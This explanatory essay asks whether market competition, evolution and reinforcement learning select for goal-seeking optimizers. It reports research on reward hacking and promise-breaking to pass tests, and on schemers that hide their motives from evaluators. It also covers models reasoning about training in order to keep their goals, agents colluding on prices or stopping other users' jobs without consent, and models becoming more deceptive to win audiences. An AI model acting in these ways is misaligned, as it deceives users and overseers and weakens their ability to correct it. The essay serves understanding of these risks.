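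The variety also has to be of the right kind. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, describe an individual who must decide which foods to look for and where. If the chance of finding each food in each place stays the same for long enough, natural selection can build in the best choices directly. A utility function is useful when these chances change too quickly for that but the individual can observe them. But each food's contribution to reproduction has to stay the same, or the inherited utility function will be wrong. Similarly, a firm that has coped with every possible change in its costs has not been tested on a change in elasticity.

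*The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2016) studies players who keep facing new games. Naive players learn how to play each game separately, while sophisticated players learn which outcomes their opponents prefer and use this knowledge in games they have never played. Sophisticated players have less to learn, because 20 possible outcomes make on the order of 160,000 simple two-player games but only 190 pairs of outcomes. They have a decisive advantage only when new outcomes appear at an intermediate rate. When new outcomes appear slowly, both types can keep up, and when they appear very fast, neither can.

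Firms might have to survive several different shocks before their survival is good evidence that they can adapt to new situations. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 firms can adapt to anything, and the other 990 follow fixed rules. Each major shock ruins half of the remaining rule-followers at random. After five shocks, about 31 rule-followers and 10 adaptable firms are left, so three-quarters of the survivors still can't adapt. After ten shocks, only about one rule-follower remains. But the shocks have to differ, because if all ten are recessions, a firm with a good fixed rule for recessions will survive them.

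Mistakes also have to be expensive. The American food chains with nearly uniform prices, for example, could survive partly because any profit they lost was small relative to their revenue.

Some critics doubt that variety favors general-purpose maximizing even when these conditions hold. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, argues that Robson overlooks relevant evolutionary research, including work on specialized mental mechanisms and on "fast and frugal" heuristics, which are simple rules that need little information. Specialized mechanisms can also work in new situations. For example, we see an object as the same color at noon and at dusk, even in a place we have never visited, because the visual system's built-in assumptions about light still hold there.

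*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* supports Robson on this point. It argues that using a separate heuristic for each new interaction may reduce fitness so much that selection favors agents who consistently optimize one utility function. This function may give weight to other individuals' payoffs, so the agents need not be selfish.

Robson's argument also doesn't imply that a maximizer will pursue what selection rewards. Robson and Robalino ask why people inherited a taste for food instead of a tendency to do whatever gives them the most children. Suppose option A produces two children with probability two-thirds and one child otherwise, while option B produces two with probability one-third and one otherwise. Someone who tries each option once, picks the one that produced more children and breaks ties with a coin flip will choose B a third of the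 time. Someone who inherited a preference for A will always choose the better option, because the preference reflects the experience of many ancestors.

Selection can produce optimizers whose goal merely accompanied success in the past. In a new environment, they may pursue that goal in ways their ancestors never could, as people with a taste for sugar did when they built candy factories. Researchers worry that AI systems could pursue the wrong goal just as capably after training. Similarly, managers who aim for market share may have done well while their industry was growing, but when it starts to shrink, their skill at winning customers may only increase their losses.

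## Does training select for AI systems that optimize?

Robson argued that varied conditions favor individuals who pursue a goal over those who follow fixed rules. AI safety researchers make a similar argument about machine learning, with training in place of natural selection. They infer that a system trained on enough different tasks will search for the best action, and some add that it will search for whatever earns the highest reward.

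### How training changes a system

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers of language models first train a network to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They usually then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses and a grader gives each one a score, called the reward. An algorithm calculates the gradient, which shows how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the expected reward. The algorithm then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that raises the expected reward, and the process repeats.

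In a simple case, this matches selection among firms exactly. Suppose a system chooses from a fixed list of actions, and each action i has one parameter η<sub>i</sub>, which determines its probability w<sub>i</sub>:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

Let r<sub>i</sub> be the reward for action i and r̄ the average reward, weighted by the probabilities. The ordinary gradient changes each parameter in proportion to w<sub>i</sub>. The "natural" gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the parameters, which removes that factor:

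$$\text{ordinary: }\ \frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)\qquad\qquad \text{natural: }\ \frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=r_i-\bar r$$

The logarithm of w<sub>i</sub>/w<sub>j</sub> is η<sub>i</sub> − η<sub>j</sub>, so under the natural gradient it grows at the rate r<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>. This is the replicator equation, with probabilities instead of market shares. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) uses this connection to derive a training rule for neural networks, and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar equation with random noise for reinforcement learning on language models.

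The factor w<sub>i</sub> makes the ordinary gradient slow to reinforce rare actions, because the system seldom tries them. The table shows how long the better of two actions takes to reach a probability of one-half when its reward is higher by 1:

| Initial probability of the better action | Time under the natural gradient | Time under the ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
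| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 5,009 |

Starting at 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent doubles the wait under the natural gradient, but makes it more than 90 times as long under the ordinary gradient.

The ordinary gradient also favors actions that are already common. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two actions are equally good and better than the rest, the more common one becomes ever more likely relative to the other. Suppose the two start with probabilities of 20 and 10 percent, and a worse action has the remaining 70. By the time the worse action is down to 1 percent, the two good ones have 92 and 7 percent. Under the replicator equation they would have 66 and 33. Someone who saw only the final probabilities might conclude that one good action was much better than the other, when it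 was just more common at the start.

### How training differs from competition

Training adjusts one system in small steps, whereas a market selects among many firms. A system's possible responses compete, since their probabilities must add up to 1, but training doesn't remove a response the way bankruptcy removes a firm. A network can stop giving a certain kind of answer and still contain most of what it needs to produce that answer.

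The gradient also provides more information than market selection, because it shows how to change every parameter at once, while market selection can only expand or shrink existing firms. But in reinforcement learning, the gradient depends on the responses the system actually produced. Many current methods compare several responses to the same prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If every response fails, they all score the same, so none is reinforced.

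Small training runs can easily miss a rare behavior. A run with 100 updates, 16 questions per update and 8 responses per question produces 12,800 responses. If a behavior appears once in 10,000 responses, it has a 28 percent chance of never appearing in the run, however well it would have scored.

Developers can supply the missing variety. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that picks 20 problems close to the limit of what a model can solve and first trains the model on a teacher's worked solutions. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen methods that the model would otherwise almost never have tried. The teacher introduces new methods, as the innovating remnant does in Winter's argument.

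Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning can discover without such help. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), some trained models are right more often on the first try but, given many tries, solve no more problems than they did before training. This suggests that training mainly made existing abilities more reliable. Other researchers report that models trained long enough on unfamiliar tasks find solutions that are new to them. Both results are consistent with the table above, since a method that starts with a small probability may just need a very long training run.

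Training also has a richer starting point than competition among firms that act at random. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that language models learn from human text what people mean by words like "honesty" before later training shapes their motives. The essay argues that this early understanding makes human concepts more likely to structure a model's motives, though a model can understand honesty without being honest.

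### Traits that spread without earning reward

When a grader scores a whole response, training reinforces everything in it, including features that didn't contribute to the score. Similarly, the firm's wasteful routine spread along with its profitable one.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average level of a trait. Let s be how much of the trait a response shows, and ω the factor by which one training step multiplies that response's probability. If s depends only on the response itself, the average level T changes by

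$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)=E[\omega s]-E[s]$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and that 80 percent of the correct answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones agree with something the user suggested. Overall, 60 percent of answers agree with the user. A training step then makes each correct answer 10 percent more likely and each wrong one 10 percent less likely, so 55 percent of answers are now correct. The share that agree with the user rises to 62 percent (0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.4), although the grader never rewarded agreement.

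Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions containing a hint from the user. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the hints were right. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes in how much incorrect hints swayed the model. A trait that no response shows can't spread, as under the replicator equation.

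In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a related method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could replace some of the guesswork in selection arguments about AI, but only for traits that someone has thought to measure.

### The argument for internal optimizers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a model that is itself an optimizer, which they call a "mesa-optimizer". They don't count a bottle cap as an optimizer, because its designer searched for a way to keep water in the bottle and the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

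The full selection argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Training favors behavior that earns high reward.
2. On varied tasks, a system that searches for good actions earns more reward than one that follows fixed rules.
3. Training can produce such a system.
4. Therefore, systems that developers train for long enough on varied tasks will be internal optimizers.
5. What they pursue will be reward, or something close to it.

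Hubinger and colleagues presented the case for internal search as a hypothesis and did not accept the conclusion about reward. Much of their paper is about systems that search well for the wrong thing.

Training tends to favor high reward, but trained systems don't reach the maximum. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) note in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that many models probably finish training without ever trying certain ways of cheating that would have scored well. These models' behavior therefore stays closer to what they learned from text.

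### Why varied tasks might favor search

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why varied tasks might favor search. Training has a total amount P of optimization to spend, measured by how many times it can halve the set of possible behaviors. It can spend this on fixed rules for each of N kinds of task, or on a general search procedure that halves the set x more times whenever the system faces a task. If building that procedure costs f(x), the optimization available for each task is

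$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Rules have to share the budget among all the tasks, while the search procedure works on every one of them. To put numbers on this, suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x²:

| Kinds of task | Best amount of search | Total per task with search | Total per task with rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

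Search adds almost nothing when there are two kinds of task, but with 100 kinds it makes ten times as much optimization available for each. This argument is close to Robson's comparison between a list of correct choices and a utility function. It has the same weakness, because it assumes that each kind of task needs completely different behavior. If many tasks share the same structure, a few good rules may cover most of them.

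Search can also be the more compact solution. The directions through one long maze may take more space than a procedure for solving any maze. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that training that favors simple solutions could produce search even when there is only one maze to solve. But search takes time each time it runs, so they expect training that penalizes slow answers to favor rules.

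Training might not produce a system that searches, even if search would earn more reward. Most training methods improve a system through small changes, and a search procedure may be useless until most of its parts are in place, so training can get stuck like Alchian's nearsighted grasshopper.

### Looking for search inside networks

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues had little direct evidence that training selects for systems that optimize. The best chess and Go programs searched ahead, but programmers had written the search procedure and used the trained network only to guide it.

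Researchers have since found signs of planning in networks that nobody programmed to plan. In 2025 Bush and colleagues reported that a network trained to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, forms internal plans that affect its later moves. The same year, Anthropic researchers found that a language model writing rhymed verse represented candidate rhyming words before it began the line. In 2024 Jenner and colleagues found that a strong chess network represents moves it would make later in the game, even when it chooses a move without a search program.

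These results support the premise that training can produce internal planning. They are weaker evidence that it produces optimizers in the full sense, because a network can represent one future move without comparing many alternatives against a goal. Similarly, a player who has memorized a combination knows the later moves without working them out.

Language models that write out their reasoning are easier to study, because they do some of the comparison in the text. In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a model considers honestly reporting that it can't finish a task. It reasons that the automated tests would then fail, and decides to make a promise and break it. That reasoning contains a goal, at least two possible actions and a choice between them, so it fits the definition of an internal optimizer fairly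 well. But Højmark and colleagues picked the example by hand, and caution that written reasoning often doesn't neatly match what a model then does.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that any optimizers that training produces won't necessarily pursue reward, even though training selects for it. In the common methods Turner discusses, reward is a number that the algorithm uses to change the network, and the network need not represent it. A system that earns a lot of reward for eating pizza may simply have learned to eat pizza. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer only if it would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

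As with a taste for salt and a desire for descendants, the two motives produce the same behavior as long as eating pizza always brings reward.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2022 with the video game CoinRun. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the right end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skillfully to the end and often ignored the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the system keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

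Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model in which they could watch this happen. They used the same multiple-choice questions with two different labels, A and B. They first taught the model to imitate two characters: Alice, who answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, and Bob, who does the opposite. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time. They then rewarded correct answers on A questions only, and the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on A questions and fell from 40 percent to zero on B questions.

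The experiment shows that reward can change which behavior a model displays while leaving the behaviors themselves unchanged. But the researchers had planted both characters, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a split. In another version, the model saw tasks labeled by year. Training on tasks from 2025 improved its results on those but left it doing badly on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Developers who hope to fix failures by continuing to train a system after its release could run into the same problem every year.

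Training may also change a system's goals instead of choosing among existing ones. In *Training for Alignment*, the economists Gao and Wolitzky (2026) study an agent whose bias shifts to fit the actions it has learned and then guides it in situations that training didn't cover. The trainer should therefore overcorrect. Suppose an agent tends to spend $10 too much, training covers half of all situations, and the new bias ends up halfway between the old one and the behavior taught. If the trainer teaches the agent to spend the right amount, it will overspend by $5 in the other situations. If the trainer teaches it to spend $2 too little, it will overspend by $4 in the other situations, and the average squared error across all situations falls from 12.5 to 10. But Gao and Wolitzky find that if the trainer is pessimistic enough about which biases are possible, the best policy may be to undercorrect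 or not to train at all.

### Several motives that earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris combine the argument from selection with Turner's objection. In their model, an AI system's behavior comes from many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what it does in particular contexts. A pattern gains influence if the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it. They describe three kinds of system that could earn the maximum reward:

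- A reward-seeker, or more generally a fitness-seeker, aims at reward or at whatever else gives it influence.
- A schemer wants something in the future, such as more paperclips, and earns reward because it must get through training to have any effect on the world.
- A kludge has a collection of narrower motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the user in conversation, which together earn as much as the others.

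A system that wants exactly what its developers intended may earn less reward than one that aims only for a high score. Suppose a coding task has 100 tests, of which 3 contain mistakes. A model that writes correct code passes 97 and a model that writes whatever passes gets 100, so training favors the second. Training could still produce the first if it starts out far more common, or if the second never discovers that the 3 tests are wrong.

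Selection alone doesn't determine which motives develop, so Mallen and Shlegeris also consider what might make some motives more likely from the start. A single general motive may need fewer parameters than a long list of narrow ones, and it works on unfamiliar tasks. Narrow motives are quicker to apply and may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward. Schemers have an advantage because many different long-term goals would lead a system to scheme.

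Partly because of commercial pressure, developers also test systems and change the training if they dislike the results. For example, they might offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal its motive, while a schemer that recognized the test would refuse. Such testing helps against some unwanted motives but could favor the systems that are best at hiding theirs.

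A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), acknowledges that the model leaves out how a system's motives might change when it reflects on them. This is a serious omission for a theory of very capable systems. The model is still useful for showing that inferring "the system wants this" from "training rewards this" overlooks several alternatives.

### Evidence that models pursue reward

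Researchers can tell possible motives apart only in situations where those motives would lead to different behavior. One source of evidence is reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its developers did not intend, for example by tampering with the tests instead of fixing the code. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that learned to do this in training also behaved worse in other situations. Højmark and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models can come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from the task. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a model that Anthropic researchers found to have no single general motive, since it hacked rewards in coding but behaved well in conversation.

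Developers can tell a model during training that a reward hack is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The hack still earns the same reward, but learning it does less to make the model misbehave elsewhere. This is hard to explain if reward alone determines what a system learns to want.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking more directly by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task in which they had to promise not to use a certain tool but needed it to succeed.

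They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training:

| Point in training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, regardless of what OpenAI's leadership preferred. Before it saw any documents, it had broken the promise about as often as in the 87 percent case.

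The experiments also covered style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader against users, leadership or the law grew during training, though on some tests the growth was small or uncertain. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the model's behavior changed much less, so it had not simply become more responsive to documents about authority.

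Training on reward hacking had a similar effect. It increased the lean of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the figure rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These results count against the view that reward plays no part in what trained systems pursue. They don't show that reward is the final goal, because the measure used can't distinguish a system that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it to avoid modification. Højmark and colleagues also tested mostly coding, where training had been intense and graders are easy to notice.

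A system that aims at reward can be wrong about how to get it. OpenAI describes how a model could recognize that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions, yet wrongly conclude that the grader rewards obeying every instruction. Its behavior would then look like neither honest refusal nor successful reward-seeking.

### Systems that reason about their own training

A firm can survive without knowing what selection favors, and so can a trained network. But a model that understands training can also choose its actions based on how they will affect the way training changes it.

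Højmark and Newman (2026) found signs of this while reviewing transcripts of the language model GLM-5.3 for Apollo Research (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). Although nothing in the tasks mentioned training or future models, the model occasionally considered that developers might train on its responses. It sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do.

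In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals afterward. Their best guess is that the habit developed from reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. If so, training strengthened a tendency because it earned reward, and that tendency has made the model better able to interfere with training.

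This could work because gradient-based training penalizes a behavior only when the system tries it, so a model that never acts on a bad goal gives the algorithm no bad action to penalize. Højmark and Newman report that models occasionally reason this way, but they do not report a model that has preserved a goal by doing so. Preserving a goal would also be hard, because the same parameters affect many behaviors and training on one can change another. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a schemer that only pursued reward during training might gradually turn into a reward-seeker, as the parts of the network that served its original goal went unused.

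## Competition among AI developers and among AI agents

Markets may also select among AI systems after training. Developers compete for customers and investors. The AI agents they sell, which carry out tasks by running code or placing orders, compete for work. People conclude from this that competition pushes developers to build more goal-directed systems, which pursue an aim with little supervision. They also conclude that deployed agents will spread if they pursue gain effectively, for themselves or their owners.

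The first could be true without selection, since developers may build what customers ask for. The second requires agents that differ from one another and a process that copies the successful ones.

### From selfish agents to gradual disempowerment

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, combines the two claims. He argues that competition leads companies and armies to hand more decisions to AI agents, and that the agents that spread will tend to be selfish. He calls an agent selfish if its behavior helps it spread at the expense of others, whatever it intends. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal can eat it.

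Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options plus some illegal ones, so Hendrycks expects it to do better and other companies to copy it. But the extra options help only if the agent judges well when to use them, and a customer who knows about them may prefer the first agent. A constraint that others can see can therefore help an agent more than the extra options would, as it can for firms whose rivals can see their motives.

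*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a later version of the argument that works even if no AI system seeks power. In this version, firms let AI systems choose investments and suppliers because the systems decide faster and better, and firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't.

They also argue that this would change whom the market serves. In the US, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP pays for labor. If AI systems did most of the work, households would lose most of their income unless governments redistributed it or people owned enough capital. Firms would still profit from pleasing buyers, but ordinary people would have a smaller share of the money to spend.

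*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people still did some jobs better than AI, firms would have less reason to replace them.

### Exact copies, few originals

Retention, one of the four ingredients of a selection argument, is strongest in AI systems. The Indian textile mills lost half of their new practices in nine years, whereas every copy of a model has exactly the same parameters. Hendrycks adds that even developers who train a model from scratch usually reuse earlier designs and data. Exact copying also preserves a model's faults, so a company that buys a model for its coding ability gets its other behaviors too.

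The case for variety among agents is weaker. Hendrycks expects many different agents because users will adapt them to their own needs, but many of these may be the same few models with different instructions. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a projection that a single product, Anthropic's Claude Code, will write over 20 percent of public code changes on GitHub by the end of 2026.

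Copies of one model can behave very similarly. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine copies had eight jobs to complete and did badly if too many copies made the same request. Groups of copies of the model Sol completed 6 jobs on average, compared with 7.25 when each copy also received a different number and 5.12 when all nine received the same number. The copies of another model, Haiku, made the same request in every condition.

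By Fisher's theorem, which Hendrycks himself cites, a market with few base models should adapt slowly, unless developers add variety by training new ones.

Similar agents may also avoid competing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion among Claude agents. The agents could keep prices up by reading public signals, without communicating directly, according to a Chinese account of the study, 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026). An agent facing copies of itself has good reason to expect them to act as it does.

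Selection also needs time. Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and that AI systems could go through many generations in minutes. But the market can't select among agents until customers have used them. If customers take a month to judge an agent, the market can complete only twelve rounds of selection a year, however fast the copying is. Developers can test agents faster, but this selects for agents that pass the developer's test rather than agents that succeed in the market.

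### Growth without profit

What counts as success depends on customers, investors and regulators, who may want different things. A company can grow without making a profit, as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's revenue rose to $17 billion that quarter, while it returned to an operating loss. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, puts the loss at $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Revenue still grew 47 percent from the second quarter to the third.

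Anthropic lost money that quarter, so it failed Alchian's standard of positive profits. Friedman's exception for firms with outside resources covers such cases. However, the loss included about $2 billion in non-cash costs for matching donations. Without them, the company would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. 赵 reports in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* that Anthropic also told investors its cash flow was positive.

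Outside capital mattered more in 2025, when the operating loss exceeded $8 billion, and it may matter again. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

If investors are right about future profits, these losses are an investment, and Friedman's argument may hold over a longer period. Otherwise, investors are funding a strategy that customers alone would not pay for. Either way, selection among AI developers depends partly on investors' expectations, which can change quickly. 吕 reports that some investors were considering a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, down from an earlier expectation of about $2 trillion.

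Growth this fast also speeds up selection. If one developer's sales grew 47 percent a quarter and its rivals' grew 20 percent, its market share would rise from 1 percent to 50 percent in under six years. The developer would probably replace its models several times in that time, so the market would be selecting developers and their methods more than any particular model.

There are also too few leading developers for bankruptcies to explain much. If they build more goal-directed systems, it is probably mainly because they expect such systems to sell. Foresight and imitation would then explain more than selection, as they do when good practices spread among ordinary firms.

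### Models that learn to please an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models to win customers, votes or attention. They used two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news events. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write like the winning version. In the version of the experiment described below, the models also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

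A third language model checked the texts for misrepresentation of products and for disinformation:

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading texts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
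| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models became less truthful in five of the six cases, despite instructions to be truthful. In the sixth, Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate.

The paper's abstract pairs some results from different training runs. It reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained without the comments and the deception figure from Llama trained with them. In the run without the comments, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7 percent.

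Extra deception explains little of Llama's success in sales. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose by 0.3 percentage points, so even if each additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, the extra deception would account for 0.3 of the 5.9 points Llama gained. The deception may have spread along with a more persuasive style, just as training can reinforce traits that happen to accompany the rewarded ones.

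Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, in 56 percent of 925 comparisons, but they judged only the text. One trained model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", though the product information did not mention silicone. A customer who received a case made of something else might return it and buy from another seller next time. The experiment therefore shows what a market would reward if buyers never learned whether a claim was true. Voters and readers are closer to that situation than shoppers are.

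### Agents that share a resource

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that work for different people but draw on the same resource. They compared teams, in which each user had a separate agent, with a single agent that served everyone. The experiments covered 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, and teams did worse in all four.

In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for a single Opus 5 agent. With Sonnet 5, teams achieved 12 percent and a single agent achieved 32 percent.

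Many agents failed by doing too little for their users. The share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever acted fell from 82 percent in teams of 4 to 25 percent in teams of 16. In a simulated clinic, when Sonnet 5's agents failed to get an urgent patient seen in time, they had often suggested a waiting list or the emergency department instead of moving a routine appointment.

In the computing experiment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.6 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a manager who looked only at total scores might well choose the more aggressive models.

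These experiments show that rules can change which behavior succeeds, but not which agents would spread, because no agent gained or lost users. Adding a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value made Claude teams of four and eight do better than the single agent. In another setting, agents often placed group orders and bookings before reading messages from the other agents. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders, 46 percent succeeded, compared with 73 percent when they also blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages.

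### Buyers as breeders

A critic of Hendrycks could reply that people select which AI agents get used. Dogs descend from wolves, but breeders kept the ones that obeyed. Companies likewise want agents that follow instructions and work reliably, and they can stop paying for an agent that pursues its own gain. Hendrycks's example of web browsers supports this reply, since people abandoned Internet Explorer after it became known as slow, unstable and insecure.

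But buyers can select only for what they can observe. Suppose an honest agent finishes 90 of 100 jobs and reports the other 10 as failures, while a dishonest agent finishes 85 but reports 95 as finished. If the buyer checks one job in five, it will find about two of the 10 false reports. The honest agent then looks better only if the buyer treats each false report it finds as worse than 2.5 reported failures.

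Hendrycks tells of a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. It rescued more children and got more steaks, until people realized it was pushing the children in.

Buyers may also test agents under the wrong conditions. Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, reports that good behavior in single agents can fail to carry over to teams, largely because agents in teams take less responsibility for problems. A company that tested each agent alone would miss this.

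Even a buyer who sees everything an agent does may not mind harm to other people. El and Zou note that disinformation usually harms the public, while the organization that uses the model benefits. An agent that deceives voters for a campaign may be doing what the campaign asked. The selection by buyers that the breeding argument describes therefore protects buyers more than it protects everyone else. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, ordinary people will also become less important as buyers.

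### Changing what the market rewards

Governments can change which behavior competition rewards. If breaking a rule earns an agent's owner $1,000 and inspectors catch one violation in twenty, a fine above $20,000 makes obeying the rule more profitable on average. Karpf (2026) makes the general point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others.

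Companies can also try to change how they compete themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom". He wrote that Anthropic had tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Karpf agrees about the danger but observes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei warns about, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

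In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and security. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay halves the lead.

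The delay shows that competition leaves at least one leading developer some freedom to be cautious. But a company with fast-growing revenue and willing investors can delay more easily than one that is struggling to catch up. Caution could also attract customers who care about reliability, so Anthropic may lose less from the delay than it seems to.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he argues countries would probably have to coordinate. A rule that binds only some developers can shift business to the others. Hendrycks also accepts that coordination could stop natural selection among AI systems, though he says such coordination would have to be unprecedented.

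### Gain-seeking behavior or optimizers inside?

El and Zou's results suggest that when an audience rewards persuasion and can't check the facts, training models on its choices often makes them less truthful. But the models learned by imitating texts that had won, so the results can be explained without assuming that the models want sales or votes. A customer who pays for results has no direct reason to care whether an agent searches for the best action or follows good habits.

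Competition might still favor agents that calculate, but as in Robson's comparison, only if they face too many situations for a list of responses to cover. Customers may create such conditions by giving agents open-ended work. Hendrycks imagines instructions such as "find new ways to make money", which no list could cover. What the work requires is a better reason to expect internal optimizers than how well an agent has sold. Developers can also build search into an agent on purpose, in which case nobody has to infer it from the agent's success.

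Hendrycks uses the history of chess programs to show how the pursuit of performance erodes safety. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, considered over 200 million moves a second using rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself to play, and people understood its decisions less well. But Deep Blue was already searching for the best move, so in this case competition changed how transparent the programs were, not whether they pursued a goal.

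The argument of Kulveit and colleagues depends least on how the AI systems work internally. A firm that hands all its purchasing to an AI system and no longer employs anyone who could do the job will find it hard to take the job back, whether the system compares every supplier or follows rules it learned in training.
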